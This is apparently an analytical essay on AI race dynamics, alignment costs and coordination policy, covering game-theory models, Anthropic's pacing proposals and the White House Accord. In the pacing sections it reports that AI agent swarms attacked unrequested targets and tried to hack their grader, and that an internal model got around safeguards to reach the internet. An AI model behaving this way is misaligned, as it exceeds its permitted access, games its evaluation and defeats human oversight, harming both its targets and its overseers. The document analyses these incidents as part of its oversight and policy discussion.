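If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore does as much harm as doubling their enmity. The table below, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2.

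| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more competitors.

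Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how competition affects the time companies take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set one pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The chance of catastrophe is 53% when two companies race and 81% when four do.

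Gan measures risk as a hazard that adds up month by month. The three companies acting together would accept another month's delay if it lowered the total risk by 0.25 percentage points. A company acting on its own would need a reduction of 8.3 points, because it bears only a third of the risk that its speed adds and because a delay lowers its chance of winning. The lower chance of winning accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. If only one company slows to the pace that the three would choose together, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit.

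These figures illustrate how a race could work but are poor forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed, and the contest gets a large share of the blame mostly because of that choice.

### What rivals know about one another

In Armstrong's model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 0% when neither team knows either capability to 42% when both teams know both. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

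Whether a race ends can also depend on what each firm knows about its rival. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a predictable point. Both may keep going until disaster if each would learn too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. But faster news can do harm when the firms trust each other moderately, because it tempts each to let the other stop first.

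The later paper by the same economists adds that firms find it harder to pace themselves when they can hide what their internal models can do. Secrecy lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds.

These findings are compatible with Armstrong's because the teams in his model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. They can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to judge how hard they must race. Developers that can respond to their rivals can also use that knowledge to detect cheating and reward restraint.

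### Two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies similar reasoning to countries such as the United States and China. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below 50%, of being first.

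A country that accelerates against a restrained rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%, the gain is 12. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 12, but if *c* is above 12, each does best by matching the other.

However large *c* is, restraint is not the best choice in every case, because it depends on what the rival does. Both countries are pessimistically assumed to bear the full cost as soon as one accelerates, so the other can accelerate without making matters worse. By contrast, in the game with two developers, a second careless developer raises the risk from 10% to 19%, so once *D* is large enough, care is the best choice whatever the other developer does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger.

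In another version, the race lasts many rounds, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose each country keeps to one strategy, and accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 9 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, neither country gains by accelerating alone as long as restraint earns at least 1 more per round. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 9 more per round. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets closer.

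If countries can base their choices on what happened before, the threat of permanent retaliation can also keep both countries restrained. A country has to detect a breach before it can retaliate, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI, at least from their own point of view. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that can release a product now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing it shows whether it is safe. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

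For example, suppose two firms have products so alike that either both are safe or neither is. A safe product earns 100 in each period, an unsafe one costs its maker 100, and there is a 52% chance that the products are unsafe. Private tests are perfectly accurate. Releasing now loses 4 on average, so the firms would do best jointly by waiting. But if the first firm to release would keep 60% of the market instead of 50%, that advantage is worth 4.8 on average, which is more than the expected loss, so both firms rush to release.

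If the first firm would keep only 55%, the advantage is worth 2.4, which is not enough to justify going first alone. But if both release at once, they share the market and each loses only 2, so a firm that expects its rival to rush will rush too. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to fear of missing out. Assurance could prevent it, as it could when *D* is between 130 and 150.

When private tests are poor, firms may instead wait too long to release. A rival's release is then the best available test of a similar product, so each firm would rather let the other take the risk. One or both may hold back even though they would earn more in total if both released. In the model, as the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from rushing to waiting, until the risk is so high that neither firm would release early anyway.

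Waiting too long to release a product is bad for the firms but may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if an unsafe product would do enough damage to society, and the future does not count for much more than the present, the public is best off when neither firm releases early. Making firms liable for the right share of the damage can align their joint interest with the public's, although each firm would still want to beat the other.

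The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but much less so for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

### Cheaper computing power

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find that making computing power cheaper to help developers afford both safety and performance can backfire. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between the two. They treat *θ*, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, as the size of the safety tax.

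Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If a developer uses four times as much computing power for each, safety and performance both double. The odds of avoiding disaster then double if *θ* is 0, stay the same if it is 1, and halve if it is 2. Cheaper computing power therefore makes equal developers safer when *θ* is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1.

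Subsidising one developer has a less predictable effect. A small subsidy may only intensify the race. A large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This result assumes the developer gains nothing from better AI except a higher chance of winning.

Helping even the developer that has more to lose from a disaster can reduce safety, because its less cautious rival cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

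### The double effect of a first-mover advantage

If being first brings a decisive strategic advantage, the winner of a race can accept the inefficiency of alignment. But before the race ends, the prospect of that advantage gives every developer a reason to cut alignment. In the game with two developers, suppose the rewards for being first grow, so that a careless developer facing a careful one can expect 80 instead of 70. Each developer then does better by being careless, whatever the other does, when *D* is below 220, compared with 130 before. If the careless developer could expect the whole prize, the limit would be 400.

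In Gan's model, too, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81% when a head start matters twice as much to winning, and falls to 49% when it matters half as much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which the winner takes everything and the loser also suffers from any disaster the winner causes. Waiting then has practically no value. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could drive even responsible actors to cut corners.

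A developer has more reason to choose safety the further ahead it is, and less reason the more it would gain by winning. When all of Armstrong's teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. Higher stakes can also shrink the lead, because a rival that stops doing alignment work moves faster and leaves the leader less time for it.

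Giving a careful developer a longer lead could therefore make AI safer, but convincing everyone that the winner will rule the world would probably make it more dangerous. Governments may find it hard to lengthen the lead without also spreading that belief, since openly backing one project can prompt rivals to start their own.

The rewards of winning also come too late to help align the system that won them. A developer could use them to align later systems, but only if the first system left the developer in control.

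### Where the models are weak

Most of these models assume that everyone knows the risks and agrees about them. In fact, AI developers disagree widely about the risks, and the most optimistic one may set the pace. Suppose *D* is 200, so that being careful would always be the better choice if both developers knew that carelessness carried a 10% risk. A developer that believes its own risk is only 5% expects 56.5 from being careless against a careful rival, compared with 50 from being careful. At the true risk of 10%, it should expect only 43 from being careless. This developer would be careless even if each side could monitor the other perfectly.

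Real people may also pay less attention to the level of risk than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices also built up a private risk. Players tended to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. The data did not support the expected difference in choices between higher and lower levels of risk. Company boards may behave differently from volunteers in a game, but the result is a reason to doubt that understanding the danger better would be enough to stop a race.

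Assuming a single prize probably makes racing look more attractive than it is, because companies earn money from many products over many years, and the second to arrive may do well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the size of the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 minus that advantage, and racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. If safety is the chance of avoiding disaster and the winner's advantage is 0.1, a company sure to lose in a safe world gets 0.9, while a company sure to win a race can expect only 0.85. Self-interest could then favour a moratorium. But a market with many prizes also gives companies many occasions to neglect safety.

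The weaker developer is more tempted to be careless than the stronger one, which a model with identical players can't show. Suppose the stronger developer expects 70 of the prize and its rival 30 when both are equally careful, and carelessness by one still moves 20 points in its favour. If the other is careful, carelessness benefits the leader only when *D* is below 110, but it benefits the weaker developer whenever *D* is below 150, because the leader has more to lose if a disaster destroys the prize. With *D* at 140, each of two equal developers would need only assurance that the other would be careful. With these unequal developers, the leader would be careful whatever its rival did, and the weaker one would be careless unless someone forced it to stop.

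## What coordination could do, and what exists

A developer that accepts the alignment tax alone may fall behind, but it keeps its place if its rivals accept the tax too. The size of the tax determines how strong the arrangement between them has to be. In his Arbital essay, Christiano matches different kinds of coordination to different sizes of tax.

A shared preference among researchers may be enough to close a small gap. Christiano expected engineers to be happier working for projects that they thought were good for people. Careless projects would then find it slightly harder to hire, and aligned systems would be somewhat better and easier to use than otherwise. He thought this could make up for a small loss of efficiency, but wasn't sure about a large one.

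If unaligned AI is only modestly more efficient than aligned AI, rules in a few leading countries could offset the advantage by slightly hindering the projects that build it. These countries don't need a worldwide treaty, because a developer that moves abroad to escape their rules leaves behind chips, engineers and customers.

If unaligned AI were many times more efficient, states would have to block it internationally, and Christiano would be surprised if they succeeded. He compares the task to nuclear disarmament. He thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap but is unlikely to handle a tenfold one (τ = 90%).

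### Coverage and penalty

Whether an arrangement works depends largely on two quantities. Coverage, *c*, is the share of relevant resources whose owners take part. The penalty, *p*, is the share of productivity that outsiders lose by staying out, through fines, more expensive chips or lost customers. An aligned participant works at 1 − τ of full productivity and an unaligned outsider at 1 − *p*, so the outsider has no advantage when *p* is at least τ.

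In the growth model, a penalty *p* reduces the rate at which outsiders gain on participants from τ*g* to (τ − *p*)*g*. The two sides reach parity after ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) / ((τ − *p*)*g*) years. The table shows this time for a tax of 50% and growth of 30% a year.

| Penalty on outsiders | 90% coverage | 99% coverage | 99.99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 31 years | 61 years |
| 25% | 29 years | 61 years | 123 years |
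| 40% | 73 years | 153 years | 307 years |
| 50% or more | Never | Never | Never |

With 99% coverage, a 25% penalty delays parity as much as cutting the outsiders' resources a hundredfold, but neither prevents it. Once the penalty exceeds the tax, an outsider who cares only about return does better by joining, so coverage should rise without further effort.

Wider coverage is still worth having, because an outsider with a hidden weapons laboratory could be dangerous even with very few resources.

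### What governments could use

A subsidy helps participants instead of hurting outsiders. It has to raise aligned output by 11% to cancel a 10% tax, and by 900% to cancel a 90% tax. It also becomes harder to afford as more participants claim it and fewer outsiders are left to help pay. Subsidies therefore suit one-off costs best. A government could pay for alignment research once and publish the results, but it could hardly pay for human review of every task in the economy. It would also have to pay for alignment specifically, since Jensen and colleagues found that making computing power cheaper can make a race more dangerous.

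Governments could also reserve advanced chips for developers that meet a safety standard. Outsiders would have to buy older or smuggled chips. If computing power is the main cost and alignment imposes a 10% tax, an outsider loses its advantage once it pays 11% more for chips. If alignment instead makes development ten times as expensive, an outsider can pay ten times the normal price for chips and still match aligned developers' costs, which leaves plenty of profit for smugglers.

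Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so it penalises careless ones most. But courts have to trace the harm to its source, and they can't collect more than the developer owns. Licensing can raise coverage quickly, because every developer above a certain size needs a licence to operate legally. But it does nothing about developers in countries without a licensing system.

All these measures except a general subsidy depend on knowing who is complying. In the two-developer game, a fine just over 4.5 was enough because a careless developer was certain to pay it. If inspectors catch only one careless developer in ten, the fine has to exceed 45, which is most of the 50 a developer can expect when both are careful.

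If inspectors instead seize everything an outsider owns when they find it, outsiders as a group gain nothing on participants as long as the chance of discovery each year is at least τ*g*. With growth of 30%, that is 3% for a 10% tax and 27% for a 90% tax, and faster growth raises the chance required. At 27% a year, about one outsider in 15 would still be free after ten years, and its resources would have grown about 15 times as much as a participant's.

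### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard it is for one company to keep a promise that could put it behind its competitors. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

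The race models predict this reasoning. The old pledge bound only Anthropic, which could rewrite it at any time, and gave its rivals no reason to slow down. The new version more accurately describes what the company will do under competition, but its most expensive measures depend on an agreement that doesn't exist.

### The case for pacing

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the rest of the industry to slow down too. The blog Noahpinion, introducing the Institute for Progress' *should we pace ai self improvement*, defines pacing as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities, which could allow time for better alignment and other precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

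He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets they had not been asked to attack, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. This alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

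Amodei thought that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing in this sense could also lower the alignment tax itself, since developers would have time to find cheaper methods before they needed them. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
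2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was binding on anyone. Anthropic committed to it on its own and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Giving evaluators access is a modest burden for a large company, but it makes the later steps more credible, because rivals have little reason to accept a limit that nobody can check.

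*'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, had all publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Agreeing in principle is easy, and none of the three who agreed promised a particular delay. But their agreement suggests that they saw the problem partly as one of assurance, in which each developer would slow down if it trusted the others to do so.

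### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

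- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

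The Accord originally had no deadlines. At a meeting in early December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January.

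By the growth model's measures, the Accord covers the American frontier fairly well but has almost no penalty. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps an unfriendly government, but no fine. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers have not signed it.

The Accord also asks for safeguards without limiting anyone's speed. Each company pays for its own auditors and staff, which probably costs the largest developers very little. If an audit found an alignment problem, and fixing it would make the model 20% less productive, the company would be expected to fix it but would get no assurance that its rivals had accepted a similar loss.

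### Slowing down alone

Two months after the Accord, Anthropic accepted a more noticeable delay. It postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to improve their alignment and protect them from theft. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of the lead.

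Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for catching misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with development. More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved.

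Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Its safety researchers can use the model immediately. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and if new frontier models arrived at that rate, the wait would take up a sixth of the time between releases. The actual loss is smaller, because capabilities researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait and lose only the new model's extra help.

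Anthropic bears these costs alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei describes the steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could drop them if its rivals got ahead. Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's latest advance, which is an early sign of rivals getting ahead.

Investors did not seem worried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. Investors may have thought that a better-protected model would earn more, or that new rules would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. A single day's trading can't show which explanation is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that any voluntary delay ruins a company.

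OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of such delays.

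### Five principles for a law

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay that also asked Congress to bind the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles, which Parekh summarises. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
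2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block both release and internal training.
3. Every company would have to accept embedded evaluators, as some banks do with their supervisors.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14.
5. Capability thresholds would stop companies from training or deploying a more capable model unless safety and security had improved to match.

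The first three principles require safeguards and make it easier to detect cheating. The last two would spread the burden of delay, because every frontier company under American law would have to slow down. With a new frontier model every 12 weeks, a 60-day wait would take up about 70% of the cycle, and a 90-day wait would be longer than the cycle. The fifth principle comes closest to making companies bear the alignment tax together, since a company could not gain a more capable model by skipping the alignment work.

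A developer blocked from training or selling a model would lose far more than 10% of its productivity, and possibly all of it. Within the United States, this penalty could outweigh even a large alignment tax, provided that the testers could recognise an unaligned system.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It argues that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This would share the cost much as Amodei's fifth principle would, but so far the proposal isn't binding on anyone.

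Amodei and OpenAI now agree on much, which makes a common rule more likely than it was a year ago. They could still disagree about where to set the thresholds, because each company has an interest in a threshold that its own next model would pass and its rival's would not.

### Congress and China

States have led AI regulation in the US, and companies and politicians dispute whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, and adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives aren't aligned.

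Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, his second newsletter on Amodei's proposals, that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing. A president who prefers companies to police themselves could still veto a law the companies did not want.

Amodei also supports three bills on the technology that China needs for advanced AI. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip exports to China, and the Chip Security Act would require sellers to track where exported chips end up. The bills would bind companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, not AI developers, so they would not make American developers align their systems. They would make computing power scarcer for Chinese developers, whether or not those developers'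 systems were aligned.

The only direct arrangement with China, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, is at an early stage. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes steps the White House took to establish it in September 2026, around a Chinese state visit. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other. It would not limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's laboratories.

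The table compares these arrangements by whom they bind and whether they spread the cost of alignment.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who checks | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic, by choice | Anthropic, with embedded evaluators | Anthropic alone |
| White House Accord | Six companies, morally | Company teams, hired auditors and board committees | Each company, for its own safeguards |
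| Amodei's five principles | Frontier companies, if Congress acts | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | All frontier companies under American law |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody yet | Not settled | All developers that agreed |
| Chip bills | Sellers of chips and equipment, if Congress acts | American government | Sellers and their Chinese customers |
| US–China hotline | The two governments | Neither can inspect the other | Almost no cost |

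### Competition law

Competition law may stop companies from privately agreeing to share the cost. A court could see rivals that agree to delay better products as a cartel that limits what customers can buy. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a lawsuit filed in September 2026 alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers.

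AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He is also a vice-chair of the task force that negotiated the Accord's deadlines.

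The two requests are less contradictory than Ferguson suggests. A developer that would slow down only if others did could reasonably accept either a law or a lawful agreement. But a law wouldn't require a broad exemption, because if Congress set a waiting period or a capability threshold, each company would comply separately, without an agreement between them.

It is harder to say what labs may do in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks contributors whether existing law can distinguish narrow, genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether agencies should issue clearer guidance. Sharing a method for detecting deception would be easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because it doesn't limit anyone's output. But release dates are where competition puts the most pressure on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and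 Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

A slowdown might also protect the companies that propose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to set. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

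The effect on rivals depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and a rule halves everyone's speed. The rival now needs six months to reach the leader's position, so the rule doubles the lead in time. A capability threshold shrinks the lead, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while its rivals catch up. Amodei proposes both kinds of limit, so his plan doesn't simply preserve the present order.

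Altman and Musk, whose companies want to overtake Anthropic, also responded favourably. This makes it less likely that the plan mainly benefits Anthropic, though their companies and Anthropic could all gain at the expense of newcomers. Applying the rules only to frontier companies would spare small developers the cost until they got close to the frontier. They would then need auditors, evaluators and perhaps a licence just as they began to threaten the leaders.

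A proposal can be right even if it benefits whoever made it. The risk that companies will favor themselves is a better argument against letting them set the thresholds than against having thresholds at all. It is also an argument for evaluators whom the companies cannot choose or dismiss, unlike the auditors they will hire under the Accord.

### Rivals in China

An American rule can share the cost among American companies and still leave all of them behind a foreign competitor. The U.S. administration took this view in 2025, when its action plan described "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The administration has since become more cautious, but many opponents of pacing AI development still make this argument.

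The time the United States could give up depends on its lead. If American developers are six months ahead and slow to 80% of their normal speed while Chinese developers do not slow at all, the lead lasts 30 months. If they slow to half speed, it lasts 12 months. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them somewhat and extend the lead. Theft would shorten it, which is one reason Anthropic is using its delay to improve security.

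Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and would keep export controls in place while seeking coordination with China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. According to Parekh, Huang, whose company sells the chips, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year.

Export controls penalize China as an outsider by raising the cost of its computing power. But if the United States keeps the controls whatever China does, they protect the American lead without giving China a reason to accept limits on its own AI development. Offering to relax them in return for inspections would give China a reason, but would also shorten the American lead if China cheated.

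If the alignment tax is small, China's participation may not be essential. A shortage of computing power could reduce Chinese developers' productivity by more than 10%, so they would gain little advantage by ignoring alignment. China's participation would matter more if the gap were tenfold, because an unaligned project could then match an aligned one with a tenth of the computing power, which is roughly the disadvantage China already has.

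### Cheating that nobody sees

A company could appear to keep every public promise while cheating internally, by training a more capable model than it admitted to or using one for research during a waiting period. Rules that apply only at release would miss some of this cheating. They would also miss some of the danger, since the incident that led OpenAI to delay training involved an internal model.

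Embedded evaluators are the most promising answer. With employee-like access, they can read internal messages, talk to researchers and notice when a large share of the company's chips is running undeclared work. They are much less useful against a company that hides a project from most of its own staff. They may also come to depend on the company's goodwill, as bank supervisors sometimes have.

Checking gets harder as the number of places to check grows. A handful of American companies train the most capable models in very large data centres, which evaluators can find. If better algorithms let a small group train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips, coverage could fall even if every signatory complied.

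International inspection is harder because an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory is following an agreement may also learn how its best model works. This applies to foreign inspectors in China and to Chinese inspectors in California. Governments could count chips and measure electricity use without seeing a model's parameters, but they couldn't tell from these checks whether the system is aligned.

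### Pausing instead of pacing

Some critics think a slower race is still too dangerous and that governments should stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI has great benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states would keep developing it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

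Mowshowitz doubts the second claim. He accepts that careful work prevents most problems with present systems, but thinks that even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, pacing could share the burden of alignment perfectly and still fail, because nobody would have an aligned system.

A halt has serious drawbacks. It would delay medical and scientific advances, give up the American lead and require an authority strong enough to stop everyone, which could become oppressive. It would also need much higher coverage than pacing, because an outsider at full speed gains only gradually on an industry that is still moving but gains on a halted one by all of its own progress. In the formula, a halt is a tax of 100%, and only a penalty that stops outsiders completely can match it.

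The two positions are closer than they sound if the capability thresholds are strict. Under Amodei's fifth principle, a company could not train a more capable model until its safety had caught up, however long that took. If alignment research stalled, the threshold would act as a pause. According to saanyaojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience*, Anthropic has also asked for the option of a temporary pause that is verifiable and coordinated across companies and countries.

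The remaining dispute is mostly about who has the burden of proof. With pacing, development continues unless testers find that safety has fallen behind, while a pause stops development until developers show that they can continue safely. The two rules should lead to similar decisions if the tests are good. But tests are likely to be poor for systems more capable than their testers, and in that case pacing lets more unaligned systems through, while a pause holds back more aligned ones.

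## Which costs the advantages could cover together

A developer may at once have a lead, a larger business than its rivals and some protection through coordination. Suppose a leader could finish a powerful AI system in twelve months if it ignored alignment. For four sizes of alignment tax, the table shows how large a lead, a penalty on outsiders or a size advantage would have to be to cover the tax by itself. These cases are illustrations, not forecasts.

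| Alignment tax | Lead needed | Penalty on outsiders | Rise in outsiders' costs | Size relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | About a week | 2% | 2% | 1.14 times |
| 10% | 1.3 months | 10% | 11% | 2 times |
| 50% | 12 months | 50% | 100% | 96 times |
| 90% | 9 years | 90% | 900% | 3.8 million times |

The last column assumes that the tax recurs with every use and that each doubling of output cuts the cost per unit by 10%.

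Almost any leader could bear a 2% tax. A company one month ahead has about four times the lead it needs to absorb it, and the preferences of engineers and customers might be enough to hold careless rivals back by 2%. A developer bearing the tax would also match an untaxed rival's costs if it were only 14% larger. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, which add about 1% to computing, are in this range.

Offsetting a 10% tax takes a lead of just under six weeks. Anthropic accepted almost exactly that delay, without a law requiring it, when it postponed training its next models. Rules in a few large countries could plausibly raise careless developers' costs by 11%, which would also offset the tax. A developer twice its rival's size could absorb the tax too.

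Offsetting a 50% tax would take a lead about twice as long as the one experts thought the United States had over China in September 2026. Doubling outsiders' costs would also offset it, but governments would have to seriously enforce licensing or chip controls. Scale helps only with some kinds of cost. If alignment takes $10 billion of research at a developer that spends $10 billion on everything else, raising that other spending to $100 billion cuts the tax from 50% to 9%. If alignment means checking every task, the developer would have to be 96 times its rival's size to offset a 50% tax.

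No AI developer has anything close to the nine-year lead that a 90% tax requires. Raising outsiders' costs tenfold would also encourage smuggling. Even if the whole tax went to research, tenfold growth would reduce it only to 47%.

### Combining the advantages

These advantages multiply. A lead of *L* months lets the leader work at *T*/(*T* + *L*) of its normal speed and still tie, where *T* is the time it has left. A penalty *p* slows the rival, and scale lowers the leader's costs. If *s* is the leader's cost per unit before alignment, as a share of its rival's, the leader keeps up as long as

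1 − τ ≥ *T*/(*T* + *L*) × (1 − *p*) × *s*

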